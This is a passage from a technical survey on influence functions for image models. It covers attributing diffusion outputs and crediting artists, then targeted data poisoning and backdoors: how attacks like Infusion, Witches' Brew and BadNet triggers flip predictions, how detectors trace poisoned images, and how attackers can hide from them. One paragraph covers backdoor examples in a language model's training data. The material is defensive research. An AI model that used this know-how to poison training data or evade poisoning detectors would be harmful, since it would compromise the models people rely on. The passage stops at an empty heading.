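On CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, the newer methods are clearly better than a similarity search. On MS COCO, their lead is much smaller, and with standard errors of about 0.02, most of the methods are hard to tell apart. MS COCO is the most realistic of the three datasets, though the models trained by Liu et al. and Serrà et al. generate only small images.

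*Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) skips the network's parameters altogether and computes the effect of a training image directly on the generated samples.

### Why less principled scores can do better

D-TRAK's success puzzled its inventors, who offer only a partial explanation. The gradient of the ordinary loss is 2(ε_θ − ε) · ∇ε_θ, while D-TRAK uses 2ε_θ · ∇ε_θ. The useful information is probably in ∇ε_θ, which describes how the prediction depends on the parameters. In a well-trained network ε_θ is close to ε, so the ordinary gradient multiplies this information by a small, largely random error.

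Zheng and colleagues also tried mixtures of the form 2(ηε_θ − (1 − η)ε) · ∇ε_θ, where η = 1 gives D-TRAK and η = ½ gives TRAK. The LDS was lowest at η = ½ and rose towards both 0 and 1. This makes sense if ε_θ ≈ ε, because the mixture is then about (2η − 1) × 2ε · ∇ε_θ. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant doesn't change the ranking, so any η well away from ½ should work about equally well. At η = ½ the constant is zero, which leaves only the small prediction error ε_θ − ε multiplied by ∇ε_θ.

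Mlodozeniec and colleagues partly blame TRAK's version of the Hessian, which is built from the same noisy loss gradients. With their EK-FAC version and the ordinary loss, they got a higher LDS than D-TRAK. But they got a similarly puzzling result when predicting changes in the lower bound on log-probability, where the gradient of the training loss worked better than the gradient of the bound itself.

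In Liu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, replacing the network's summed output with the ordinary loss lowered TID's AUC from 0.84 to 0.76. Adding correction terms that the exact derivation requires changed the AUC by less than 1%. Switching to the kind of Hessian approximation that Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer on theoretical grounds lowered it from 0.84 to 0.79. The two groups used different scores and tests, so both could be right about their own methods.

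Using the same random noise for the generated image and the training images seems to matter more than most of these choices. Without it, TID's AUC fell to 0.76. In MUCS, the same change lowered the AUC on MS COCO from 0.76 to 0.61, the largest drop of any change that Serrà and colleagues tried. A theoretically correct score can therefore do badly if its estimates are too noisy.

Choosing a score by how well it works requires retraining tests. These are feasible for CIFAR-10 but not for Stable Diffusion, so a score without a sound theory has no support there from either theory or tests.

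### Finding the source of harmful, private or copied images

If a generator produces something it shouldn't, its owner might want to find and remove the training images responsible. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give this as one reason for their work. But the retraining tests described here used small photographs, paintings and everyday scenes, not harmful or private images.

Those tests also count any change in the picture as a success, even if it doesn't solve the model owner's problem. For example, if a generator makes a violent image and the owner removes the top-ranked training images, the retrained model might make a different violent image from the same noise. Content that the model learned from many thousands of images is probably easier to remove by running a detector over the whole training set.

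Private images are different because the problem may be a single photograph. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that generators sometimes reproduce training images almost exactly, although Wang and colleagues note that most outputs are distinct from any one training image. A search for similar images should find the source of a near-exact copy, so influence scores aren't needed. They could even mislead, since models tend to copy images that appear many times in the training data, and each duplicate may get a low score because the others would make up for its absence.

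### Crediting artists

Wang and colleagues ran a test that resembles the search for an artist's work. They used 20 versions of Stable Diffusion, each given extra training on one or a few example images. Half the versions got examples of an object and half got examples of an artist's style. The task was to find those examples among 100,000 other images. On objects, unlearning did about as well as specially trained image features, and on artists' styles it did much better. But the extra training makes the examples unusually influential, so a painting that was just one image in Stable Diffusion's huge original training set would be much harder to find.

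Different training images can also influence different aspects of a generated picture. For a watercolour of a dog, some may have taught the model about dogs and others about watercolour. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, separate the two by changing one part of the prompt and recording how the network's internal activity changes at each step. They trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it draw red triangles. When they traced the shape, 92% of the ten top-ranked training images were triangles, compared with 34% for TRAK, which is about what chance would give if the three groups were the same size. This test checks only whether the labels match, and a blue triangle can match without having influenced the picture. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), another method for attributing single concepts, still makes some errors, and the paper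 calls for better benchmarks and more precision before anyone relies on such methods in copyright disputes.

Even perfect influence scores might not be a fair basis for payment. Like duplicate images, two artists who paint in nearly the same style could both get almost nothing. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging a contributor's effect over all the groups of other contributors they could join, so two interchangeable artists would get equal shares. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) and *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) both credit whole contributors instead of single images.

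Tracing an image can cost more than the image itself. Wang and colleagues note that image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per image. At two dollars per GPU-hour, 2.3 hours of unlearning would cost more than four dollars, and D-TRAK's 47 seconds would cost about 2.6 cents, roughly a quarter to a half of the image's price. The millisecond methods would cost almost nothing.

### Mismatched captions in CLIP's training data

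Some of CLIP's training captions don't fit their images. Finding them is like finding wrong labels, except that each image-caption pair affects training in two ways. One is through the match between the image and its own caption, and the other is through comparisons with other captions in the batch.

TRAK treats matching images with captions as two classification tasks, picking the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption, and adds up the log-odds of the two correct answers. Park and colleagues used this to choose which image-caption pairs to remove in their MS COCO experiment, but they didn't test whether pairs with negative scores are mismatched or whether removing them improves the model.

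*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) adds the second effect. It gives a pair's image a weight in the other captions' matching tasks and calculates how the loss changes as that weight falls from 1 to 0. To first order, the loss on another caption falls by the probability that the model wrongly matches that caption with the image. Suppose the model gives a caption's own image a probability of 0.7 and the wrong image 0.2. The formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.20, and removing the wrong image from the calculation lowers it by 0.22. (The paper prints the reciprocal of this probability, which would give the most weight to the images that the model confuses least.) The paper reports that the scores detect mismatched pairs and come close to the results of retraining.

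### Accuracy for review, payment and legal claims

If a person will review the results, only the top of the ranking has to be good. A reviewer who gets 50 candidate sources for a suspicious image loses only a few minutes if 40 are irrelevant. The fast methods are probably good enough for this on datasets the size of MS COCO, and a similarity search is a sensible second check. Combining the two may help, since adding similarity searches to MUCS raised its AUC on MS COCO from 0.76 to 0.80. To find mismatched captions, the scores also need the right sign, because the bad pairs are at the bottom of the ranking.

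Payment requires much more. The sizes of the scores have to be right, because they determine how much each person gets, but today's best methods discard them. The network that imitates unlearning learns only the order of the images. TID rescales every gradient to the same length and squares the result, so it can't distinguish an image that helped from one that did harm. Who gets paid would also depend on the method. Serrà and colleagues found that the top-ranked images of almost any two methods overlapped by no more than 35%, even though several of those methods easily beat random removal.

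The standard for legal responsibility is similar. Mlodozeniec and colleagues think their estimates aren't accurate enough for copyright cases, and Liu and colleagues warn that scores alone don't establish copying or a right to compensation. The two sides in a dispute could retrain a small generator several times without the artist's work and compare the results, but doing this for a model the size of Stable Diffusion would cost far more than most claims are worth.

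## What do influence estimates show about a model's exposure to poisoned training images?

Training sets collected from the web contain images that strangers could have altered before posting. In targeted data poisoning, the attacker wants the trained model to misclassify one test image and leaves its other predictions alone, so the attack can't be detected from overall accuracy. In the clean-label version, the altered images keep their correct labels. Influence functions can help measure how exposed a prediction is, because the formula for estimating the effect of removing a training image also works for altering one.

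### From removing an image to altering it

Altering a training image is equivalent to removing it and adding the new version, so the formula for correcting a label also predicts the effect of an edit. Koh and Liang point out that this holds even for large changes to the image, because the formula only assumes that one image has little weight in the training set. For small changes, differentiating the predicted parameter shift with respect to each pixel and multiplying by the test gradient gives the predicted rise in test loss per unit of change in that pixel. If these values are large, a slight edit to the training image could change the prediction substantially, so Koh and Liang proposed using the size of these values to measure how vulnerable a model is.

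In the example with the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, raising the 10 to 11 moves the fit from 4 to 4.25. For the test value 1, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and it actually rises by 0.78. Raising any of the other three values by 1 has the same effect, even though removing the 10 changes the fit far more than removing the 3. So an example's removal score is a poor guide to how much someone could change the loss by altering that example.

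Koh and Liang found that ambiguous and mislabelled training images were the most effective ones to alter when poisoning a classifier, because the classifier fits them badly. Correcting label errors may therefore make a model slightly harder to poison.

### One altered photograph among 1,800

Koh and Liang tested the formula on their dog and fish classifier, an Inception v3 network with only its last layer trained on 1,800 photographs. The classifier labeled 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. For each of the 591 separately, they looked for an invisible change to the training data that would flip the prediction after retraining. Changing one training photograph flipped 335 of the predictions (57%), changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one.

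Changing a single training image could also affect many predictions at once. Koh and Liang took 30 pictures of one dog and altered one training photograph to raise the average loss on all of them, which changed the classifier's predictions for 16. The altered photograph showed both a dog and a fish, and the classifier's confidence had been lower on it than on any other training image.

These figures come from actual retraining, so they don't depend on the formula being accurate. But the altered photographs still rounded to the same 8-bit pixel values as the originals, so saving them in an ordinary image file would erase the change. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how sensitive the classifier was than of what an attacker could have done by posting pictures online.

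The classifier was sensitive partly because only its last layer was trained, with 2,048 weights fit to just 1,800 images. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a classifier can fit every training image, including an altered one, and misclassify similar test images as a result. Koh and Liang expected larger training sets to make their attack harder.

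Shafahi and colleagues used a simpler method on the same task, without influence functions. For each of 1,099 test images, adding one altered image to the training set flipped the prediction, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on average. The 57% success rate of influence-guided changes was therefore far below the classifier's real exposure. A defender can't conclude that a prediction is safe just because influence-guided changes fail to flip it.

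Networks are harder to poison when all their layers are trained. When Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer of a small network on CIFAR-10, adding one altered image hardly moved the boundary between the classes. Training changed the early layers until the network again represented the altered image like the rest of its class. With about 50 altered images, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time.

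When a hospital trains only a last layer on fixed features, influence scores are most accurate, but a single bad image can also do the most damage to the model.

### Infusion

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to a network with no frozen layers. They trained a tiny ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, chose a test image and a target class, and used EK-FAC to estimate which small edits to 100 training images would push the prediction towards that class. After retraining on the edited data, the target class's probability rose in all 2,000 trials, by an average of 23 percentage points. The target class was the network's top prediction in 37% of trials, up from 10% before the edits.

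The starting figure is 10% because Rosser and colleagues paired each of 200 test images with all ten classes, including the one the network already predicted. In the 1,800 trials where the target was a different class, the prediction changed to the target 547 times (30%). The rise in probability varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

Random noise of the same size as the edits had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits mattered. The edits also had a larger effect than replacing one training image with a mislabelled copy of the test image. Inserting 100 such copies usually had a larger effect than the edits, but a person checking the data could notice 100 copies of a car labelled "ship".

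The retraining covered only the last of ten epochs. When Rosser and colleagues repeated more of the training, the effect generally shrank. This fits Schioppa and colleagues' finding that influence functions can predict the results of only a limited number of further training steps. The smaller effect matters in practice because images planted on the web would usually be in the training set from the first epoch.

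Edits computed for one network had a weaker effect on another. Rosser and colleagues computed edits on the ResNet and on a simpler convolutional network for 300 combinations of test image and target class. Most transferred poorly to the other network, though for some pairs of classes the effect was close to that on the original network. The method was even less effective on a language model with eight million parameters, where it rarely changed the top prediction. Rosser and colleagues conclude that there is no good evidence that such edits would still work over a full training run.

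### Direction and size

The edits in *Infusion* moved the probability in the intended direction every time, although surveys of data poisoning have been sceptical of influence functions. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues cite Basu and colleagues' results and conclude that influence functions don't capture how modern deep networks depend on their data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also calls influence-based poisoning of deep networks an open challenge.

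Both can be right, because changing a prediction requires a much less accurate estimate than forecasting the size of the change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an edit is a vector in 3,072 dimensions. To first order, the effect of an edit of fixed length is the largest possible effect multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the edit and the best direction. For a random edit, the cosine is typically about 0.018 and is as likely to be negative as positive, so the effects of 100 random edits mostly cancel out. An edit that followed an estimate with a cosine of 0.3 would still be far from the best direction, but it would have about 17 times the effect of a typical random edit, and the effects of 100 such edits would add up.

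Poisoning a model may not require the Hessian. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) used only gradient directions to change chosen predictions of ImageNet classifiers trained from scratch.

Forecasting whether a prediction will flip also requires knowing the size of the effect. Suppose a classifier's log-odds favour the right label over a wrong one by 4, and the formula predicts that altering 100 training images would shift them by 5 towards the wrong label. The prediction flips if the forecast is right, but not if the true shift is half as large. EK-FAC's errors were larger than that in Ilyas and Engstrom's removal tests, where its scores had the wrong order of magnitude. *Infusion* is good evidence that the estimated directions are useful, but a defender would still have to retrain the model to find out which predictions flip.

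### Which predictions are most exposed?

A defender who can't guard every prediction equally can use the influence formula to estimate how many altered training images it would take to flip each one. The estimate is the classifier's lead for the right label divided by the largest shift in that lead that altering one image could cause. If the lead is 4 and each altered image could shift it by 0.1, flipping the prediction would take about 40 images, or about 400 if each could shift it by only 0.01. To rank predictions by vulnerability, these estimates only need to be in roughly the right order.

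Nobody seems to have tested such a ranking on a large vision model. Koh and Liang only proposed the measure, and Rosser and colleagues didn't use theirs to predict which test images would be easiest to flip. Ranking ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would also take as much compute as training a ResNet-50 500 times, at roughly 1% of a training run per image. A defender could instead check a few hundred important predictions.

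Researchers have tested several other measures of exposure, mostly on smaller problems. Yang and colleagues found that the number of training examples whose removal would flip a text classifier's prediction is related to the classifier's confidence but provides additional information. Counting removals can understate the danger, because a wrong label pushes the model in the wrong direction. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that for half of CIFAR-10's test images, mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images would flip the prediction, compared with removing up to 250. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies how well a single prediction resists changed labels, but only for linear classifiers.

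The largest test of whether anyone can predict vulnerability in advance doesn't use influence functions. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) argues that average success rates hide large differences between targets. The researchers ran an existing attack on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, with each of the nine wrong classes as the goal. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in all eight training runs, while 17% worked in fewer than 40% of runs.

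To predict which images would be easy targets, the researchers trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image was labeled correctly across all epochs. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 plane images labeled correctly most often, and 94% of the time on the 50 labeled correctly least often. The 94% figure may be somewhat inflated because clean networks already misclassify some of those images.

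The final network's confidence could not replace this record. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at planes that the networks had sometimes misclassified during training but ended up almost certain about. The attack caused these to be misclassified as birds 91% of the time, compared with 47% for planes that the networks had classified correctly almost throughout training.

Consistency mattered more when the attacker could alter fewer images. These are the success rates for photographs of dogs, which are easy targets overall:

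| Share of training images altered | Most consistent dogs | Least consistent dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

The measure is much better at separating the extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Across 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the success of this attack was only −0.14, although it was −0.51 for a second attack. It also failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. In one test, the attack succeeded in 66% of attempts against the most consistent images but only 25% against the least consistent. Xu and colleagues think the networks had learned these classes too poorly for the record to be very informative.

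Their second measure is closer to the influence calculation. It is the size of the single gradient step that would make a trained network give a test image a particular wrong label. Computing it for all nine wrong classes takes about a second per image, and it usually showed which wrong class was easiest to induce. But it measures only how far the model would have to move, not how strongly an attacker could push it there by altering training images. The influence formula estimates the strength of that push, so combining it with the step size would be a natural next test.

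A ranking of predictions by their vulnerability to poisoning may depend on how the model was trained. Goldblum and colleagues report that many poisoning methods work less well than claimed when the network, optimizer or random changes to the training images differ from those in the original experiment. A defender should therefore check whether the same predictions look vulnerable when the training setup changes.

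A ranking would let defenders focus on a few predictions, by having a person check them or comparing them across several models. Protecting every prediction can reduce the model's accuracy. Differentially private training, for example, limits how much any one example can affect the model, usually by adding noise to the gradients. When Geiping and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, getting their attack's success rate below 15% lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 points.

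## Can a poisoned prediction be traced back to the poisoned images?

A company may not notice that someone poisoned its training data until its model makes a serious mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign in a driving system. Its engineers then have one misclassified image and the training set, but they don't know what the attacker did or to how many images. They must find the images that caused the mistake and remove their effect without discarding too much good data.

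Influence scores seem well suited to finding the poisoned images. An attacker who controls 1% of the training images has to change the prediction using only those images, so they should influence it far more than most others do. The engineers can pair the misclassified image with the wrong label the model gave it, then score every training image against that pair. A positive score means that a training image supports the mistake, and the poisoned images should rank highest.

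In deep networks, influence functions often fail to trace a poisoned prediction back to the poisoned images. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, tested this with a backdoor, a kind of poisoning that makes a model misclassify any image containing a chosen trigger. They stamped small black-and-white patterns on 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and changed those images' labels. Each class had its own pattern, which appeared on 50 images. For each of 100 test images with a pattern, they looked for the 50 training images from which a ResNet-9 had learned it. EK-FAC's top 50 contained about three of them on average. TRAK's contained fewer than one, no better than chance. Ranking the training images by how similar their features were to the test image's found 49 of the 50.

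### Why poisoned images can get low scores

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, traced the problem to the loss. They trained ResNet-9 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". These networks classified every test zero as an airplane, while networks trained without the zeros classified handwritten digits almost at random, so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. Yet influence functions ranked photographs of frogs as most influential, and none of the four methods tested reliably put zeros in the top five.

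The zeros look like one another and unlike everything else, so a network soon fits them almost perfectly. Their losses were typically several orders of magnitude smaller than the photographs', and an image with a tiny loss has a tiny gradient. Suppose a network gives a poisoned image's label a probability of 0.9999 and a clean image's label 0.9. If their features are about the same size, the poisoned image's gradient is about a thousand times smaller. The clean image then gets a dot product with the test image's gradient about ten times as large, even if the poisoned image's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the test image's (a cosine of 1) and the clean image's gradient is almost perpendicular to it (a cosine of 0.01).

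The low score may be correct, because removing one of 150 similar zeros changes very little, as with near-duplicate photographs. But a defender needs to know the effect of removing them all.

### Ignoring the size of the gradient

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, renormalised influence, divides each gradient by its own length, so that only its direction counts. In the example, the poisoned image then scores 1 and the clean image 0.01. Their best version applies this to TracIn:

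GAS score = Σₜ ηₜ cos(∇L(z_test, θₜ), ∇L(z, θₜ)),

with the same sum over checkpoints as in TracIn. GAS stands for gradient aggregated similarity. A variant rescales each layer separately, because the first and last layers of a ResNet-9 hold 0.04% of the parameters but produced more than half of the gradient's length.

To remove an attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd delete the training images with unusually high scores, retrain, and repeat until the model stops making the mistake. They tested this on ResNet-9 networks with two attacks on images:

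| Attack | Training images | Poisoned | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, two CIFAR-10 classes | 10,000 | 150 | 131 | 49 |
| Clean-label poisoning, five CIFAR-10 classes | 25,000 | 50 | 33 | 5 |

Test accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points. The procedure doesn't stop until the prediction on the known test image changes, so the attack's success rate on that image was certain to fall to zero in both cases. The other images carrying the backdoor trigger are a better test. The attack succeeded on 90.5% of them before the removal and 11.9% afterwards, or 6.7% with layers rescaled separately.

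The same scores can help find attacked test images before anyone has noticed a mistake, because an attacked image has more extremely influential training images than usual. Hammoudeh and Lowd measure how far each training image's score lies above the median, then rank test images by how extreme their top scores are. This usually put the attacked image first, even for the clean-label attack, which was the hardest to detect.

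GAS needs checkpoints from training, which a company may not have kept. It can also do worse when some classes have many more images than others. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found this problem in both GAS and Poison Forensics, a method that repeatedly clusters the training data and discards the innocent clusters.

Tailor and colleagues' own method, InfoLoss, found all 50 poisoned images in their backdoor test. It searches for the set of training images whose removal would most increase uncertainty about the prediction. For a single image, this is close to dividing an influence score by a measure of the image's own influence, which also keeps large gradients from dominating.

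Averaging scores over several training runs is less reliable. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 handwritten 0s and 1s from MNIST. Influence scores from two networks that differed only in their random starting parameters had a correlation of 0.02. They then put a trigger on 100 of the 0s, relabelled these as 1s, and averaged the scores over 20 networks. Every method they tried gave the poisoned images higher average scores than the clean ones. In the same test on about 800 handwritten letters, only TracIn and the cosine similarity between gradients scored the poisoned images higher on average. Influence functions failed there even with an exact inverse Hessian, so a poor approximation wasn't the cause.

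### Delta-Influence

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Influence*, look at how the scores change when they alter the test image. They first released the work in 2024 as *Δ-Influence*. The method needs one misclassified test image, the trained model and the training set:

1. Pair the test image with the wrong label that the model gave it, and score every training image with EK-FAC.
2. Alter the test image with a standard edit, such as blurring, rotating or changing the colours, and give it a random new label.
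3. Score every training image again and subtract the old score from the new one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other edits and labels.
5. Flag a training image if its score falls past a threshold nearly every time. One exception usually works best.
6. Remove the effect of the flagged images, for example by retraining without them.

The new label does most of the work. For an unaltered test image x, the difference between its losses with two labels is

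L(x, new label) − L(x, wrong label) = f_wrong(x) − f_new(x),

where f is the network's output for each label. The change in an image's score is therefore the predicted change in this gap if the image were removed from training. A poisoned image holds the wrong label's lead up, so its score falls. (The paper prints the influence formula with a minus sign, which would turn the falls into rises, but its results follow the convention used here.)

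Many clean images also support the wrong label. If a backdoor makes cats look like trucks, ordinary photographs of trucks also raise the output for "truck". Editing the image helps separate poisoned images from clean ones. In one test on CIFAR-100, the scores of all 125 poisoned images fell after every edit, while the scores of clean images showed no clear trend. Flagging only the images whose scores fall past a threshold on nearly every edit therefore excludes most clean images. If a clean image had an even chance of falling past the threshold on each edit, and the edits were independent, requiring it to do so on at least nine of ten edits would flag it only about 1% of the time.

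Li and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 training images. They used three attacks:

- BadNet puts a small patch in the corner of some training images and changes their labels.
- The frequency trigger does the same with a faint pattern spread over the whole image.
- Witches' Brew, by Geiping and colleagues, is a clean-label attack on one chosen test image.

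After retraining without the flagged images, each attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on both datasets. The best rivals, plain EK-FAC scores and a detector called activation clustering, got below 5% in three of the six cases. These are the approximate numbers of images behind the published percentages:

| Dataset and attack | Poisoned images | Delta-Influence: found | Delta-Influence: flagged | EK-FAC: found | EK-FAC: flagged |
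|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 500 | 500 | 3,760 | 500 | 17,200 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 97 | 2,900 | 87 | 10,900 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 500 | 496 | 2,800 | 336 | 12,000 |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 125 | 125 | 4,300 | 121 | 13,400 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 78 | 3,700 | 59 | 15,000 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 350 | 339 | 910 | 245 | 7,700 |

Even at its best, Delta-Influence flagged more clean images than poisoned ones. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, its precision was 13.3%, compared with 2.9% for EK-FAC. EK-FAC's precision was low despite an AUC of 0.89 because only 1% of the images were poisoned. Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, EK-FAC's precision was 0.8%, slightly worse than picking images at random.

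Changing only the label or only the image works less well than changing both. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, changing only the label flagged about 7,900 images, including all 500 poisoned ones. Changing only the image flagged about 460, of which 132 were poisoned, so it missed nearly three quarters of the poisoned images.

Li and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of the attack, but they chose its thresholds by how well it detected poisoned images in validation data. A company facing an unknown attack has no such data. This may not matter much, because Li and colleagues report that a threshold of zero generally works well.

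They then moved to Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 9,500 training photographs. Delta-Influence again stopped all three attacks. So did plain EK-FAC, but with a larger loss of accuracy. Knowing more misclassified test images helped against BadNet:

| Known test images | Delta-Influence: precision | Delta-Influence: accuracy | EK-FAC with voting: precision | EK-FAC with voting: accuracy |
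|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 79.7% | 22.1% (no voting) | 68.7% (no voting) |
| 5 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 34.2% | 75.4% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 79.9% | 48.9% | 77.8% |

Voting here means flagging only the training images that score highly for nearly all the known test images. EK-FAC with ten test images was about as precise as Delta-Influence with one. For the frequency trigger, going from one test image to ten raised Delta-Influence's precision only from 25.8% to 28.7% and did not improve accuracy.

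Nobody seems to have compared Delta-Influence directly with renormalised influence. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's backdoor test, about 73% of the removed images were poisoned, far more than in Li and colleagues' CIFAR tests. But Hammoudeh and Lowd's test used fewer classes and different attacks, and their method retrains the model after each round of removal.

### Stopping an attack with a fifth of the poisoned images

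In tests of the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence found only 97 of the 500 poisoned images (19.4%), but retraining without the images it flagged stopped the attack completely. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 403 poisoned images and kept the 97, the attack succeeded every time. On CIFAR-100, removing the 78 poisoned images that the method found stopped the attack, but removing the other 47 did not.

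Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the altered images cause the wrong prediction, and that their method finds those few. That may be right, but the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, while the other removed set contained none. All the flagged images appeared to support the wrong prediction, and in Ilyas and colleagues' tests, removing a few hundred well-chosen images was often enough to flip an ordinary prediction. Removing the clean images alone might therefore have corrected this one. Retraining with only the 97 poisoned images removed would settle the question.

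The result also depends on which image the method starts from. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of the misclassified test image, the method found only 8.4% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, and the attack still succeeded every time. On CIFAR-100, it found 84% and stopped the attack.

### Detectors that don't use influence

Other detectors look for poisoned images in the network's features and usually don't need a misclassified test image. Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two clusters and removes the smaller one. Spectral signatures removes images that lie unusually far along the directions in which the features of their class vary most. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, activation clustering found at least 93% of the poisoned images, but it flagged about 22,000 of the 50,000 training images.

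Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ask for different evidence. Their detector needs a few training images that an expert has checked, by default two poisoned and 20 clean. It compares every other image with these, using features from a network trained on a separate dataset, and removes those that look more like the poisoned ones. Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and 500 poisoned images, Han and colleagues averaged these results over 20 trials:

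| Detector | Poisoned images removed | All images removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% |

Deep k-NN removes images whose labels differ from those of most of their nearest neighbours. It found only 8% of the poisoned images and still nearly stopped the attack, which supports Li and colleagues' view that few of the poisoned images matter. However, accuracy also fell from 94.9% to 90.1%, and removing 225 of 50,000 images shouldn't lower it by almost five points. Something else about the training probably differed, and that could also have weakened the attack.

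SAGE was much more precise than Delta-Influence, but the confirmed poisoned images it starts from may be harder to get. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. The two methods could be combined, with Delta-Influence listing suspect images, an expert confirming that two of them are poisoned, and SAGE finding the other poisoned images.

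How well a detector works also depends on the attack. In Han and colleagues' tests, activation clustering cut the success rate of one backdoor from 91% to 4% but left another at 89%. SAGE cut the two rates to 13% and 27%. FLARE, which uses features from every layer, got both below 8%, but it removed so much data that accuracy fell to about 54%.

These detectors may struggle because most use a model already trained on the poisoned data. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied a backdoor that changes 3% of CIFAR-10's labels and none of its images. A ResNet-32 trained on the data misclassified 99.7% of the test images that contained the trigger. When the attack targeted dogs, a nearest-neighbour check on the poisoned network's features had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. The same check on features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels,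 had an AUC of 0.97. Influence functions use the poisoned model's gradients, so they may have the same weakness, although Dey and Islam didn't test them.

They also found that a better detection score doesn't guarantee a safer model. When the attack targeted dogs, confident learning had a higher AUC than their own check but left 2.6 times as much of the attack in place after retraining. Finding more of the wrong labels also stopped helping after a certain point. A defender should therefore judge a detector by testing the retrained model.

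### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who expects defenders to use influence scores can try to make the poisoned images look ordinary. Hammoudeh and Lowd simulated this by altering the images to change the prediction while keeping their GAS scores low. The average precision of the ranking fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the attack became less successful. Across four pairs of classes, the procedure still corrected the prediction. It found between 18% and 85% of the poisoned images and removed at most 0.18% of the clean ones.

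Limited memory restricted the attacker in this test to 40 poisoned images and four checkpoints, which lowered the attack's success rate from 78% to 64% before the attacker tried to hide anything. The people who invented the defence also ran the test, as with Cohen and colleagues' detector of adversarial images. They acknowledge that their method may miss attacks that use very few poisoned images, or so many (a tenth of the data, for instance) that the images no longer stand out.

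Li and colleagues didn't test Delta-Influence against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could try to spread the effect over so many images that no single score falls past the threshold. An attacker could also add images designed to make the defender delete good data. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting this risk by capping removals. Dey and Islam did test an informed attacker, and the detector that worked best against ordinary attacks was the first to fail.

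### Larger models and datasets

The largest vision experiments use ResNet-18 and Imagenette. There seem to be no tests on full ImageNet, a large vision transformer or CLIP, so the evidence on larger models comes from text. RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, was tested with a training set of about 67,000 sentences, 50 of them poisoned. GAS removed 99.6% of the poisoned sentences and 0.02% of the clean ones.

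Gradient-based methods have done less well on newer language models. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) searched for backdoor examples in the training data of Qwen3-8B. Gradient similarity found between 11% and 22% of them, compared with 10% for random choice, and the attack still worked about 80% of the time after retraining. Feature similarity found 49%, though its results varied a lot between runs. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also found that gradient methods did poorly at this task, while a method based on the model's internal representations had a precision of nearly 100%.

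False alarms become a bigger problem as datasets grow, because an attacker needs only a small share of the data. Han and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 images, by buying expired web domains. In the CIFAR tests, Delta-Influence flagged between 1% and 8% of the clean images. Even a 1% rate would wrongly flag about four million images in LAION-400M, a hundred times the number the attacker could have controlled.

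### What a defender can afford to miss

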